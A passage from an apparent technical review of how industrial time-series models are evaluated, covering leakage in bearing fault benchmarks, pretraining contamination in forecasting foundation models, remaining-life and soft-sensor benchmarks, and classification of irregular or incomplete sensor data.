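Vieira and colleagues removed this confounder by training each model once and testing it both on bearings it had never seen and on held-back recordings from its training bearings. They used WDCNN, a fairly small convolutional network, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of training rounds throughout.

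Their measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), averaged over the fault types. For one fault type, it is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random recording with the fault than to a random recording without it. Guessing gives 50%, and the figures should not be read as accuracies. With the frequency spectrum of the vibration as input, the results were as follows:

| Dataset | New bearings | Training bearings under changed circumstances | Unused part of the training recordings |
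|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 90.21% | 94.15% (more severe damage) | 100.00% |
| Paderborn | 61.25% | 92.27% (new operating condition) | 100.00% |
| CWRU | 64.34% | 99.96% (new load) | 100.00% |

In the most striking result, on CWRU, each network learned from just three recordings, one for each fault type, all with the same fault size and load. The leaked test used the same three bearings at other loads, while the clean test used bearings with other fault sizes, so the drop from 99.96% to 64.34% includes any difficulty added by the change in size. Vieira and colleagues also left out healthy recordings because they could not prevent leakage from them. The scores therefore measure only how well the networks identify which part is damaged, and an operator cannot use them to judge how well the networks detect whether anything is wrong at all.

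Vieira and colleagues examined the features that contributed most to the decisions of one of these networks. The features had similar values across recordings from the same bearing, whatever the load, but inconsistent values for other bearings with the same type of fault. One would expect this if the network had learned to recognise the bearing.

The Paderborn experiment is the better evidence, because the damage developed naturally in accelerated wear tests and the network learned from many more recordings. The network scored 100% on repeat measurements of the training bearings under familiar conditions, 92% under a new operating condition, and 61% on new bearings. A study that splits by operating condition measures only the smaller of these two drops. The score on new bearings varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 18 points over 20 splits, but the difference is much too large and consistent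 to be chance.

The Ottawa data show the smallest effect. That dataset includes recordings of every bearing when healthy, slightly damaged and severely damaged, so a model can't tell whether a bearing is faulty just by recognising it. This probably explains some of the difference from the other datasets. The leaked test set was also only partly leaked, because only some of the severe-damage recordings were exchanged.

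Leakage also hid which input worked best on new bearings. The envelope spectrum, an alternative to the frequency spectrum, shows how often the strength of the vibration rises and falls, so it picks up the regular knocks from a damaged part. On new Paderborn bearings, it scored 77%, against 61% for the frequency spectrum. It scored four points lower than the frequency spectrum on familiar bearings under a new operating condition, and the two scored the same on unused parts of the training recordings.

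*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal in a very different setting. Its classifiers estimate a person's position in a mine from smartphone measurements of how ore and rock distort the Earth's magnetic field. A random split with overlapping windows overstated precision by 0.14 compared with a test on a new phone, and by 0.41 compared with a test on a new person. The ranking of input formats under the random split did not reliably predict their ranking in the harder tests. The gaps in precision combine leakage with the real difficulty of a new phone or person because, unlike Vieira and colleagues, the researchers did not hold the trained model fixed.

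### More recordings or more bearings?

If a model learns the quirks of individual bearings, training on more bearings should help, even without more data. Vieira and colleagues tested this on the Ottawa data by assigning one, two, three or four of the five bearings per fault type to the training set. They adjusted the number of passes through the data so that every network saw about the same number of training samples. Performance on new bearings still improved with each additional training bearing. The trend was the same on Paderborn, CWRU and a fourth dataset from Hanoi.

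A dataset can have many recordings but cover few physical units. The Paderborn selection has 1,360 recordings of only 17 bearings, while the Ottawa dataset has 60 recordings of 20 bearings, each in three states. With tuned settings and a strict split by bearing, the best result was 93% on Ottawa and 80% on the much larger Paderborn selection. The datasets also differ in other ways, but 20 repeat measurements of the same bearing under the same condition add less information than measurements of 20 different bearings would.

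The same shortage affects the test set. The standard error formula in the first section assumes independent test cases. One Ottawa test set has up to 240 one-second segments, but they come from 24 recordings of eight bearings, and segments from the same recording get very similar scores. Putting more bearings into the training set improves the model but leaves fewer to test it on.

The clean results would worry a maintenance department more than the averages suggest. If the detector must catch 90% of faults on new bearings, the false-alarm rate on the Ottawa data is between 7% and 9% for the rings and balls but 46% for the cage. On the Paderborn data, it is 24% for the inner ring and 60% for the outer ring. (The false alarms here include recordings with a different fault, so a crew that opened the machine would sometimes find other damage.)

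### What the published scores rest on

Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 that train and test on bearing data from a single dataset. Eight used a random split, nine split by operating condition, and one did not describe its split. None reported splitting by bearing. Sixteen reported scores of 98% or higher, including five that reported 100%.

Ten of the 18 were selected at random from one leading journal, and the researchers gathered the other eight from elsewhere, so the sample is small and partly hand-picked. But the findings agree with earlier reviews they cite. One found designs open to the same bias in 40 of 41 papers on the CWRU data, and another found rigorous splits in only six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024.

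Leakage may also have made deep learning look better than it is in this field. With strict splits, a random forest using hand-designed features beat the deep network on CWRU (85% against 75%) and on the Hanoi data (81% against 77%), though the network did better on the other two datasets. Vieira and colleagues suspect that deep networks gain more from leakage because they have more capacity to memorise. This is plausible and fits the artificial example, but their fixed-model experiments used only the network, so they did not measure whether a random forest would have gained less.

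The original Paderborn study, however, reported 98.3% accuracy with what appears to be a strict split by bearing, and at least two later studies also reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results from the published descriptions. Their best AUROC was 80%, on a slightly larger selection of bearings. Accuracy and AUROC are different measures, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

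The choice of test bearings may explain the higher scores in earlier studies. The 80% figure had a standard deviation of 13 points over 100 random splits, so a study that used a single favourable split could report a much higher score. The earlier studies may also have used better features. In that case, 61% and 80% would reflect the limits of this network, and diagnosing faults on new bearings would be easier than those scores suggest. The same trained network would still perform differently on familiar and new bearings.

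### When the same machine stays in service

Vieira and colleagues assume that maintenance crews will replace bearings, so a useful model must work on new ones. But many machines run for decades, and a model that monitors only one compressor can learn traits specific to that machine. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives the general rule that test data should relate to the training data in the same way that data in actual use will. A study of small drones, *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), likewise rejects random splits of windows only when they are used to estimate performance on a new flight.

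In their UCR audit, Swelam and colleagues also had to make assumptions about use. Two of the gesture datasets contain the same four people. In GesturePebbleZ1, the model trains on everyone's first session and is scored on their second. In GesturePebbleZ2, it trains on two people and is scored on the other two. Swelam and colleagues count the GesturePebbleZ1 split as leakage because they assume the device must work for new wearers. That split would be the more appropriate test for a watch that its owner calibrates once.

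Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017) debate a stronger objection in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. Max Little argues that splitting by patient can itself distort the result. If each patient's measurements cluster around that patient's own typical values but are otherwise independent, a random split gives training and test sets with the same distribution, but a split by patient does not. Splitting by patient also withholds information from the model, so a lower score might reflect a poorer model rather than the removal of leakage.

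Saeb and his co-authors reply that a diagnostic tool will be used on new patients, so the original mix of patients is the wrong target. They point out that with a random split and a small group, one could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. The point about a poorer model was harder to answer in 2017. For bearings, the experiments with a fixed model resolve it, because the network that scored 92% and 61% on the Paderborn data was trained identically in both cases. The Paderborn standard deviations support Little's warning that results vary widely when there are few units.

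When a patient is already in the model's training data, Gaël Varoquaux recommends holding out that patient's future measurements, which is a time-wise split within one unit. Saeb and his co-authors agree, and add that a random split would still be wrong because the model could use later information about the disease to label earlier records.

A bearing normally fails only once, and all its recordings before then are healthy. A fault-detection model in service will therefore not have labelled examples of the fault from the bearing it monitors, but a split by load puts such examples in the training set. Testing within one machine makes more sense for conditions that recur, such as a filter that clogs every few months. For the Porto compressor, which has three reported failures, one could train on the period that includes the first two and test on the third. That would be a fair test of a model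 for this compressor, although a single failure is very little evidence.

The unit to hold out can also be an operating condition rather than a physical object. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) uses pressure recordings from pipes that carry gas and liquid together. Recordings made at different times but at the same gas and liquid flow rates are much more alike than recordings made seconds apart at different flow rates. The study therefore holds out whole flow conditions. Splitting by time would not be enough if the test period included flow rates from the training period.

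### Series that a foundation model has already seen

The splits discussed so far depend on the researcher controlling what the model learns from. Researchers lack that control with time-series foundation models, which developers pretrain on huge collections of series and users then apply with little or no further training. These collections come largely from the same public sources as the benchmarks. The evidence on how much this overlap matters is about forecasting.

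Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues traced the datasets used by 22 time series foundation models in *Challenges and Requirements for Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). They found no sign that any developer had tested a model on its own training data. But datasets used to train one model are often used to test another, and only 6% of all the datasets were not used in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning.

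Dataset names and cited sources don't reliably show whether two collections share data. The training collection of Chronos, Amazon's forecasting model, includes five-minute and hourly "Solar" data for all US states, while the "Solar" data in the forecasting benchmark GIFT-Eval covers only Alabama and is averaged over longer intervals. Two collections include ride-hailing data from 2015 and cite the same source for it, but one covers Uber and the other Lyft.

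A model can also gain from training on other series that merely cover the same period as the test data. Meyer and colleagues trained a small forecasting model on stock indices from several countries and tested it on the American S&P 500 index in 2020. When the training data included 2020, the average error during the pandemic crash was about 12% lower than when the data ended in 2019, although the S&P 500 itself was never in the training data. After the beginning of May, the errors were practically the same. The model trained on 2020 data may simply have learned what a crash looks like, which would be useful knowledge and not leakage. In a factory, two sensors that record the same power cut would create a similar overlap.

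The most careful measurement so far found that having seen the test data in training helped a model only slightly. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) measured this with daily rainfall from American weather stations in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* They confirmed value by value that 299 test windows were in the Chronos training files, and compared them with windows from nearby stations whose records were not in those files. Chronos did slightly worse on the series it had seen, because these were harder to predict. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimate that having seen a series reduced the forecasting loss by at most 5% to 6%.

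To find out why the effect was so small, they planted copies of series in the training data and continued training several models. Forecasts improved detectably only after 8 to 80 exposures to an exact copy, depending on the model, and one model, Moirai, showed no improvement even after 320. Chronos was probably trained on each day of the rainfall records only about once in its original pretraining. TimesFM, Google's model, also improved on series that appeared in its training data only as near-copies or blended with others, so removing exact duplicates would not fully protect a test of that model.

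These limits apply to one model family and one kind of data, and the study could reliably detect only effects of 11.5% or more. Yang and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from an experiment by the GIFT-Eval team, in which Moirai did worse on most of the affected datasets after being retrained without the benchmark's training portions.

*TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing directly whether a model has already seen a dataset by briefly fine-tuning the model on it. The idea is that familiar data should require less adjustment. When Yang and colleagues tried one part of this method, it responded to the planted copies but did not pick out the rainfall series that Chronos had seen.

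Overlap between pretraining and test data probably raises scores less in classification than in forecasting. When a forecasting model is pretrained on a full test series, the pretraining data include the values it will be tested on predicting. A classifier pretrained without labels has been exposed only to the test inputs, and must still learn from the training set which label goes with each one.

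## Are regression benchmarks any closer to industrial use?

Very few of the tasks in the public archive for extrinsic regression come from industry.

Tan, Bergmeir and colleagues (2020), in *Time Series Extrinsic Regression*, assembled the first 19 datasets. They cover health, household energy, the environment and the sentiment of news stories, plus one forecasting task about Covid-19 deaths. When Guijo-Rubio and colleagues expanded the archive to 63, they added a category called "equipment monitoring" with six datasets:

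| Dataset | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| ElectricMotorTemperature | Currents, voltages, and ambient and coolant temperatures of a motor on a test bench | Highest rotor temperature in 30 seconds |
| GasSensorArrayAcetone and GasSensorArrayEthanol | Signal from a gas sensor in a rig that imitates sniffing | Concentration of acetone or ethanol |
| LPGasMonitoringHomeActivity | Humidity near wine, bananas or neither | Concentration of petroleum gas |
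| MethaneMonitoringHomeActivity | Temperature in the same experiment | Concentration of methane |
| WaveDataTension | Wave height in a ship simulation | Average tension in a line |

Only the motor is clearly an industrial machine. The archive also has a year-round record from a real wind turbine, listed under energy. But of the 63 datasets, 29 concern the environment, including 12 sets of soil spectra, and none involves predicting a machine's remaining life.

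Some of these datasets have the same leakage problem as the classification archives. Guijo-Rubio and colleagues pooled the training and test data and split them again at random for most of their experiments. In DailyTemperatureLatitude, where the task is to estimate a city's latitude from a year of temperatures, the 39,200 series come from only 1,000 cities. A random split therefore puts other series from nearly every test city in the training set, with the same latitude. The 464 series in each gas-sensor dataset come from at most 58 gas samples, so the training set will usually contain another recording of the same sample as a test series. The motor data come from sessions of one to six hours, cut into 30-second windows. A rotor's temperature changes little in 30 seconds, so a test window's neighbours in the training set have nearly the same target temperature.

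### Comparing errors in different units

Root mean square error (RMSE) is in the units of the target, which makes it hard to compare across datasets. In Tan and colleagues' results, ROCKET has an RMSE of 132.8 on one household power dataset and one that rounds to 0.00 on two of the flood datasets. A simple average of these errors would depend almost entirely on the power dataset.

The usual solution is to rank the methods on each dataset, as in classification. Tan and colleagues also report a scaled error, e / (e + m), where e is the method's RMSE and m is the median RMSE of all methods on that dataset. A method with the median error scores 0.5, one with half the median error scores 0.33, and one with twice the median scores 0.67.

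A method's ranking can depend on how its errors are summarized across datasets. Among the eight methods in the final comparison by Guijo-Rubio and colleagues, an ensemble of InceptionTime networks comes third by average rank and has the lowest error on 18 of 62 datasets, but it comes last by average raw RMSE. That average mostly reflects the few datasets with very large target values, but the ensemble does sometimes fail completely. On a dataset that estimates people's alcohol levels from the movements of their phones, it predicted almost the same value every time. Average rank does not show such failures, which an engineer monitoring one machine would want to know about.

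### Tree ensembles do well

Tan and colleagues compared 13 methods on the original 19 datasets. ROCKET came first but was not significantly better than random forest or XGBoost, two general-purpose tree ensembles that ignore the order of the readings. With so few datasets, two methods had to differ by 4.2 places in average rank for the difference to be significant.

When Guijo-Rubio and colleagues repeated the comparison on all 63 datasets, random forest came first and was significantly better than ROCKET. Rotation forest, another tabular method, did better still. Of the methods they tested, only DrCIF and FreshPRINCE significantly beat rotation forest, and both also use trees. DrCIF is a successor to the interval forest CIF, while FreshPRINCE calculates almost 800 summary features for each series and gives them to a rotation forest.

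The strongest newer result comes from *TS2TabPFN* (Merlin and Silva, 2026), which follows the same approach. It feeds similar summary features into TabPFN 2.5, a foundation model for tables that takes the whole training set as input and needs no further training. This method had a lower error than DrCIF on 51 of 55 datasets, and a lower error than FreshPRINCE on the same number. The paper leaves out the archive's other eight datasets because the model would have needed too much memory, which could also be a problem with large industrial datasets.

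The archive may favour tabular methods for two reasons. First, many of its series cover exactly one day or one calendar year, so a given column always refers to the same hour or date. Rotation Forest's losses on UCR Augmented showed how much it relies on such alignment. Second, several targets are close to an average of the input. The wind turbine task, for example, is to estimate a day's average power from that day's torque readings. Summary features work well for this, but may work less well when the target depends on the order of events.

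### Predicting remaining life

The best-known benchmark for research on remaining life is C-MAPSS, named after the NASA simulator of a large turbofan engine that generated its data. *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset* (Ramasso and Saxena, 2014) explains that researchers turned to simulation because data from machines in service may show a fault growing but seldom follow it to failure, and because companies often cannot share their data.

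*Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* (2008) introduced the data and describes the simulation that produced them. Each engine starts with a random amount of wear and then loses flow and efficiency at an exponential rate. A health index tracks the smallest of several operating margins, and the engine fails when the index reaches zero. The training data cover each engine's whole life, with one snapshot of the sensors per flight. Each test record stops before failure, and the model has to predict how many flights remain.

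C-MAPSS consists of four main datasets with 100 to 260 training engines each. The simplest has one type of fault and one operating condition, and Ramasso and Saxena found that 22 of 40 publications used it. No more than four publications used any one of the other three. Ramasso and Saxena also warn that many published comparisons are invalid because researchers interpreted the datasets in different ways.

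C-MAPSS covers only cruising flight, as *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) points out. Its successor, N-CMAPSS, simulates complete flights with climb, cruise and descent. Its flight profiles come from real recordings, and each engine's wear depends on how it has been used. But the engines and their failures are still simulated, and the engines fly in a condition no airline would allow. *Fault Prognosis of Turbofan Engines* (2023) notes that they keep flying in an unhealthy state until they fail catastrophically, after about 75 flights on average.

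Researchers usually cap the target in these benchmarks:

y = min(remaining flights, cap)

The remaining-life target is capped because a healthy engine gives few clues about whether it will last another 150 flights or another 200. On C-MAPSS, the cap is often 125 flights. *CruiseBench* (Cheng and Miao, 2026) sets it for each part of N-CMAPSS by estimating when the damage reaches 5% of its final level. In the DS02 subset, abnormal wear lasts at least 41 flights and reaches the 5% level after about seven, so the cap is 34.

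Lowering the cap also lowers the error. Cheng and Miao trained a network called TSMixer with three different caps. Averaged over nine subsets, its RMSE was 4.6 flights with the highest caps, 3.5 with the middle ones and 3.0 with the lowest. The error fell because the target had a smaller range, not because the network had become better at predicting failure. Errors are therefore not comparable between papers that use different caps, and some of the earlier studies that Cheng and Miao list do not report a cap. The studies also differ in their inputs. One gave its model the simulator's health parameters, which control the damage and would not be available from a real engine.

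The other convention is an asymmetric score, which penalises late warnings more than early ones. If d is the predicted remaining life minus the true remaining life, each prediction adds

- exp(d/10) − 1 if d is zero or positive (the model expects the engine to last too long)
- exp(−d/13) − 1 if d is negative (the model expects it to fail too soon).

Overestimating by 20 flights adds a penalty of 6.4 points, and underestimating by 20 adds 3.7. Because the penalty grows exponentially, a single overestimate of 60 flights adds 402 points, as much as 63 overestimates of 20 flights. One engine can therefore decide which method wins.

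### Parts that are replaced before they fail

Complete runs to failure are rare in industry because maintenance exists to prevent them. If a workshop replaces a working part after 150 days, statisticians call the record censored, because it shows only that the part would have lasted longer.

Suppose three parts would last 100, 200 and 300 days, an average of 200, but the workshop replaces every part that reaches 150 days. Only the first part fails, so a model trained on failures alone would learn an average of 100 days. Counting the replacements as failures would give 133 days, and the model would partly be learning the maintenance schedule. Survival analysis avoids both mistakes by using, for each replaced part, the probability that it lasts at least 150 days. But it cannot supply the missing readings from the last days before failure, which are the most useful for predicting failure.

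Censoring also affects testing, because RMSE requires the true remaining life, which nobody knows for a part that left service in working order. In the SCANIA truck data, a C-MAPSS-style error could be calculated only for the minority of trucks that had the component repaired, and even a repair does not prove that the part was about to fail.

The value of a prediction also depends on what the maintenance department can do with it. *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (2023) therefore compares algorithms on C-MAPSS together with maintenance policies. It notes that real engine maintenance also depends on how busy the workshop is and how long parts take to arrive.

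### Soft sensors

A soft sensor uses readings that a plant already collects to estimate a quantity that is slow or expensive to measure. In the pharmaceutical industry, soft sensors can reduce the need for laboratory tests that cost money and delay production (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025, *Industrial AI Robustness Card*). The paper's example is a soft sensor that estimates the concentration of penicillin in a simulated fermentation tank.

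The soil datasets in the regression archive resemble this task because their targets are laboratory measurements, but each soil sample is a separate case with its own label. A plant might record its temperatures and pressures every minute and send one sample a day to the laboratory, which gives 1,440 sets of readings for every label. The result might arrive six hours later, and the model must match it to the readings from when the sample was taken. If the process changes in the meantime, bad estimates may go unnoticed until the result arrives.

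The laboratory results also make it possible to recalibrate the sensor while it is in use. A common method is to add a correction b to the model's estimate f(x) and update it after each result y:

b_new = (1 − λ) · b_old + λ · (y − f(x))

Here, λ is between 0 and 1 and controls how quickly the correction responds. Suppose fouling makes the model read 2 units too low, and λ is 0.5. The remaining error is 1 unit after the first laboratory result, 0.5 after the second and 0.25 after the third. A higher λ would correct the bias faster but would also pass more of the laboratory's measurement errors into the estimate.

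A fixed training and test set does not allow for any of this. If conditions have changed between the two sets, the test score may underrate a soft sensor that staff would recalibrate every day, but it could still be a fair measure of one that nobody can recalibrate. ElectricMotorTemperature is an example of the second case. Measuring rotor temperature in a commercial vehicle is neither reliable nor economical, so the model gets no more labels once it is in a car.

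### Errors that an average hides

A regression model can have a good average error and still be wrong when it matters. Suppose two models predict the remaining life of an engine at four points:

| Flights actually remaining | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 115 | 105 |
| 70 | 75 | 75 |
| 40 | 45 | 45 |
| 10 | 15 | 25 |

Both models have three errors of 5 flights and one of 15, so both have an RMSE of √75, or about 8.7. They also have the same asymmetric score, because that score depends only on the size and direction of each error. But if the airline removes an engine when the prediction falls below 20 flights, Model A triggers the removal with ten flights left and Model B does not.

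Capping the target and the predictions at 60 flights helps here because it removes the errors at 100 and 70. Model A's RMSE falls to 3.5, while Model B's is still 7.9. Reporting the error separately for the last 20 or 30 flights would show the difference more directly.

But a cap can also make a useless model's error look acceptable, because the target stays constant for much of each engine's life. On the DS04 subset, where the cap is 43 flights, two of the networks that Cheng and Miao tested had an RMSE of about 14, while TSMixer's was 4.7. For an engine that lasts 75 flights, always guessing 31 would also give an RMSE of about 14, so the two networks may have learned little more than to predict the average.

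Forest-based regressors also fail when the true value lies outside the range of the training targets. A random forest predicts by averaging training targets, so it can't predict a value above the highest one it was trained on. If the motor never exceeded 100 °C on the test bench, the forest will predict at most 100 °C when the rotor reaches 130 °C. Rotation forest, DrCIF and FreshPRINCE, which do so well on the archive, have the same limitation. Random splits hide this weakness because the test targets come from the same range as the training targets. A linear model can predict values beyond that range, but they are right only if the relationship stays the same at higher temperatures.

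Sensor offsets are also more harmful in regression than in classification. In a linear model, an error of δ in one sensor changes the prediction by w · δ, where w is that sensor's weight. If a coolant sensor reads 5 °C too high and its weight is 0.8, every estimate of rotor temperature is 4 °C too high. A classifier's label changes only if the offset pushes the case across a decision boundary. If the regression model's RMSE on clean data is 3 °C and its errors average zero, the offset raises the RMSE to √(3² + 4²) = 5 °C, a degradation of 1.7. Rescaling would remove the offset, but it would also remove the level that the model needs, as with the Porto compressor's current. The archive's regression datasets keep their original scales.

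### Benchmark and plant results

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same models on a public benchmark and in a working plant, for either remaining life or soft sensors. Windmann and colleagues used a simulated process, as did Cheng and Miao, whose experiments are the most informative recent ones on remaining life.

Cheng and Miao show that a model's lead can disappear when the data become more varied. On cruising flight alone, TSMixer had an average RMSE of 3.46 flights, against 3.89 for TCN, a convolutional network. On complete flights, TCN had 2.95 and TSMixer 3.00. That difference is too small to show that TCN is better, especially as TSMixer's results varied much more between repeated runs. The complete flights also provided about four times as many training windows, so the change may not be due to climb and descent alone. For every run, Cheng and Miao reported the lowest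 test error reached at any point in training. An airline could not choose its model that way, because it would need to know in advance when its engines will fail.

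## What happens when readings are unevenly spaced or missing?

Sensors in a plant rarely all report at the same regular times. A controller may store pressure every second but temperature only every minute, because temperature changes slowly. Wireless messages get lost, or arrive late and carry the arrival time instead of the measurement time. If two devices' clocks differ by three seconds, the log will show one event at two different times. A maintenance crew may also switch off the whole logger for a day.

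*Time-IMM* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, groups such causes by whether a system records only when something triggers it, can record only at certain times, or should have recorded regularly but failed to. One of its datasets comes from a computing cluster that logs a machine's state only while jobs are running. A plant that records a pump's readings only while the pump is running would produce the same pattern. The cause determines what one can safely do about a gap. The laboratory robot described earlier stored a record only when something had changed, so repeating its last value across a gap is correct. If a gap comes from a lost message instead, the value may have changed in the meantime, and repeating the last one is a guess.

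### Uneven, incomplete or ragged

Spinnato and Landi (2025), in *PYRREGULAR*, classify irregular data by its form instead of its cause. Suppose a pump has one channel for temperature and one for pressure:

| Irregularity | Temperature (minute) | Pressure (minute) | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven sampling | 0, 1, 4 | 0, 1, 4 | The intervals differ |
| Partial observation | 0, 1, 2 | 0, (1), 2 | The reading due at minute 1 is missing |
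| Raggedness | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 2 | The channels do not share timestamps |

Raggedness also covers channels that start and end at different times, and whole series of different lengths. A log may have just one of these problems, though many have several.

In this example, an array with one column per minute has an empty cell for pressure at minute 1 whether the cause is partial observation (a reading was lost) or raggedness (no reading was planned). Most software marks both with the same symbol, but Spinnato and Landi built a data format that distinguishes them.

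### When a gap is informative

The harm a gap does depends on why the reading is missing. Statisticians classify the reasons using a scheme that Donald Rubin proposed in 1976. Let X be the complete data, including the unrecorded values, and let M indicate which values are missing.

- **Missing completely at random:** P(M | X) = P(M). A radio link loses one message in a hundred, whatever the messages contain.
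- **Missing at random:** M depends only on values that the log does contain. The network loses more temperature messages when motor load is high, and the load is in the log.
- **Missing not at random:** M depends on the missing values themselves. A temperature sensor cuts out when it gets too hot.

Suppose the true temperatures of a bearing over six minutes are 70, 75, 80, 95, 100 and 85 °C, and the sensor cuts out above 90 °C. The four recorded values average 77.5 °C, while the true average is 84.2 °C. Filling the gap with a straight line gives about 82 and 83 °C for the two missing readings, which hides the overheating. The gap is the best remaining evidence of overheating, and a model can use it only if its input still marks which readings were missing.

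Sometimes the fact that a reading was taken is itself informative. *Measurement-Triggered Channel Memories for Irregularly Sampled Clinical and Wearable Time Series* (2026) points out that doctors often order a laboratory test because they expect the result to matter. A plant operator who suspects a fault may likewise take an extra oil sample. A model can learn that extra samples tend to precede faults, but its predictions then rely partly on the operator's suspicion, and it will lose that information if the plant switches to a fixed sampling schedule.

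Spinnato and Landi also discuss structural missingness, in which the design of the system creates a pattern of gaps. Their examples include a firmware update that causes week-long gaps. If a plant updated only its older machines, a model might associate those gaps with wear.

### What a regular grid does to the signal

Most classifiers need an array, so unevenly spaced readings must first be placed on a regular grid. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of generating synthetic series, describes the usual procedure of choosing an interval, moving each reading to the nearest cell, and marking the other cells as missing. With an interval of 1, readings at times 1, 4 and 6 leave cells 2, 3 and 5 empty.

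Each step can distort the signal. On a one-minute grid, a reading can move by up to 30 seconds, which may hide that a valve closed before the pressure rose. When many readings fall in the same minute, they are usually averaged, so a one-second spike from 6 to 12 bar becomes a single reading of 6.1 bar.

Filling the empty cells causes other problems. Repeating the last value creates flat stretches that look like a frozen sensor. Linear interpolation makes the signal too smooth. If each reading has independent noise with variance σ², a value halfway between two readings is their average, so its noise has variance σ²/2. A classifier could learn to recognise gaps from this smoothness. Interpolation also needs the next reading, which a live system doesn't have yet, so a test on interpolated recordings gives the model information it would not have in time for an alarm.

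Another option is to discard the timestamps and close the gaps. For their benchmark, Spinnato and Landi replaced the timestamps in each series with consecutive numbers, so that minutes 0, 1 and 4 become positions 1, 2 and 3. If a temperature rises steadily by 2 °C a minute from 60 °C, the readings at those minutes are 60, 62 and 68 °C, and without the timestamps the rise appears to speed up.

### A network that keeps track of gaps

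GRU-D, which Che and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a recurrent network: it reads a series step by step and updates an internal state. Besides the reading x, it receives a mask m, which is 1 if the reading exists and 0 if it is missing, and the time δ since that channel's last reading. In place of a missing reading, it uses

x̂ = γ · x_last + (1 − γ) · x̄, with γ = exp(−max(0, w · δ + b)),

where x̄ is the channel's average in the training data. The network learns w and b for each channel, so it can trust an old temperature for longer than an old pressure.

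Suppose the last temperature reading was 90 °C, the average is 70 °C, w is 0.1 per minute and b is 0. After one minute without a reading, γ is 0.90 and the network uses 88 °C. After ten minutes it uses 77 °C, and after 30 minutes it uses 71 °C. The internal state fades in a similar way, so old information loses influence.

For the overheating bearing, this estimate moves in the wrong direction, towards normal. But the network also receives the mask, so it can learn that a missing temperature after a high one is a warning. For this to work, the training data must contain enough of these gaps, and they must indicate the same thing when the model is deployed.

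### The pyrregular benchmark

Spinnato and Landi tested whether such models beat ordinary classifiers on irregular data. Their study, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, compared 12 classifiers on 34 datasets. They ran every classifier with default or recommended settings and did not fill in missing values beforehand. The irregularities occurred naturally in all but one dataset, which was synthetic.

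The measure was the macro-averaged F1 score. For one class, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the class's cases that the model finds and the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. The macro average gives every class equal weight, so a model cannot score well by ignoring a rare fault.

ROCKET ranked first, although it ignores the timestamps. The version tested combined MiniRocket with LightGBM, a method that builds many small decision trees. The next group of methods, which did not differ significantly from one another, included BORF, which counts short symbolic patterns, and LightGBM applied directly to the readings. GRU-D ranked near the bottom, as did a neural controlled differential equation, a network that treats the readings as points on a continuous curve.

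A method that does well on the standard archives also came first on this benchmark, which is some evidence against the claim that regular benchmarks mislead. But 22 of the benchmark's 34 datasets come from those archives, UCR and UEA, and 19 of the 22 are irregular only because their series differ in length. The readings within each of those series are complete and evenly spaced.

In a follow-up, *A Time-Aware Bag-of-Receptive-Fields for Interpretable Irregular Time Series Classification* (Spinnato, 2026), ROCKET ranked third on the other 15 datasets, behind two new variants of BORF and ahead of plain LightGBM. ROCKET's strong result therefore does not depend entirely on the datasets with unequal lengths.

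### Do models built for missing data do better?

The ranking changed on partially observed datasets, where SAITS and BRITS, two networks that learn to estimate missing values, scored higher than ROCKET, BORF and LightGBM. Spinnato and Landi suggest that modelling missing values explicitly can be highly beneficial.

Part of this advantage seems to come from a default setting in LightGBM. Two of the seven partially observed datasets, DodgerLoopGame and DodgerLoopWeekend, contain traffic counts from near a baseball stadium, with only about 1% of the readings missing. On each, ROCKET, BORF and LightGBM all get the same score that a model would get by always predicting the same class. This is probably because LightGBM by default requires at least 20 training cases in every branch it creates. These datasets have only 20 training series each, so its trees could not split the data.

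Spinnato's follow-up supports this explanation, because it includes BORF with a simple linear classifier, ridge, in place of LightGBM:

| Macro F1 | ROCKET with LightGBM | BORF with LightGBM | BORF with ridge | BRITS | SAITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DodgerLoopGame | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| DodgerLoopWeekend | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

BORF with ridge matches or beats both specialised networks without treating the gaps specially. SAITS averages 0.54 on the four other partially observed datasets it completed, where LightGBM averages 0.56. The case for using models built for missing data is therefore weak with default settings.

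Results are better after tuning. Spinnato and Landi tuned ROCKET, BORF and LightGBM on two medical datasets, one for predicting deaths in intensive care and the other for predicting sepsis, and compared them with published results for specialised networks. More than 90% of the cells in each dataset are empty. The best specialised networks did best, sometimes by a small margin. LightGBM was fourth on the sepsis data, where it beat GRU-D, but ROCKET did poorly.

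The comparison of tuned methods more closely matches the situation of a plant with one important machine and a team of engineers. A company that wants to monitor hundreds of different machines with little attention to each may do better with a method that works with default settings.

### How industrial is the evidence?

Only one of the 34 datasets comes from a factory. It records garment production teams, with details such as the number of idle workers, and the task is to predict whether a team was efficient. It has 24 series, of which six are for testing, and four of those six belong to the "efficient" class.

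ROCKET scored 0.40 on this dataset, the same score it would get by labelling every team efficient. BORF and LightGBM also scored 0.40, and the minimum branch size may again explain their result, since there are only 18 training series. GRU-D and BRITS scored 0.78, which means they got five of the six test series right instead of four. That difference of one test series is the benchmark's only evidence from factories.

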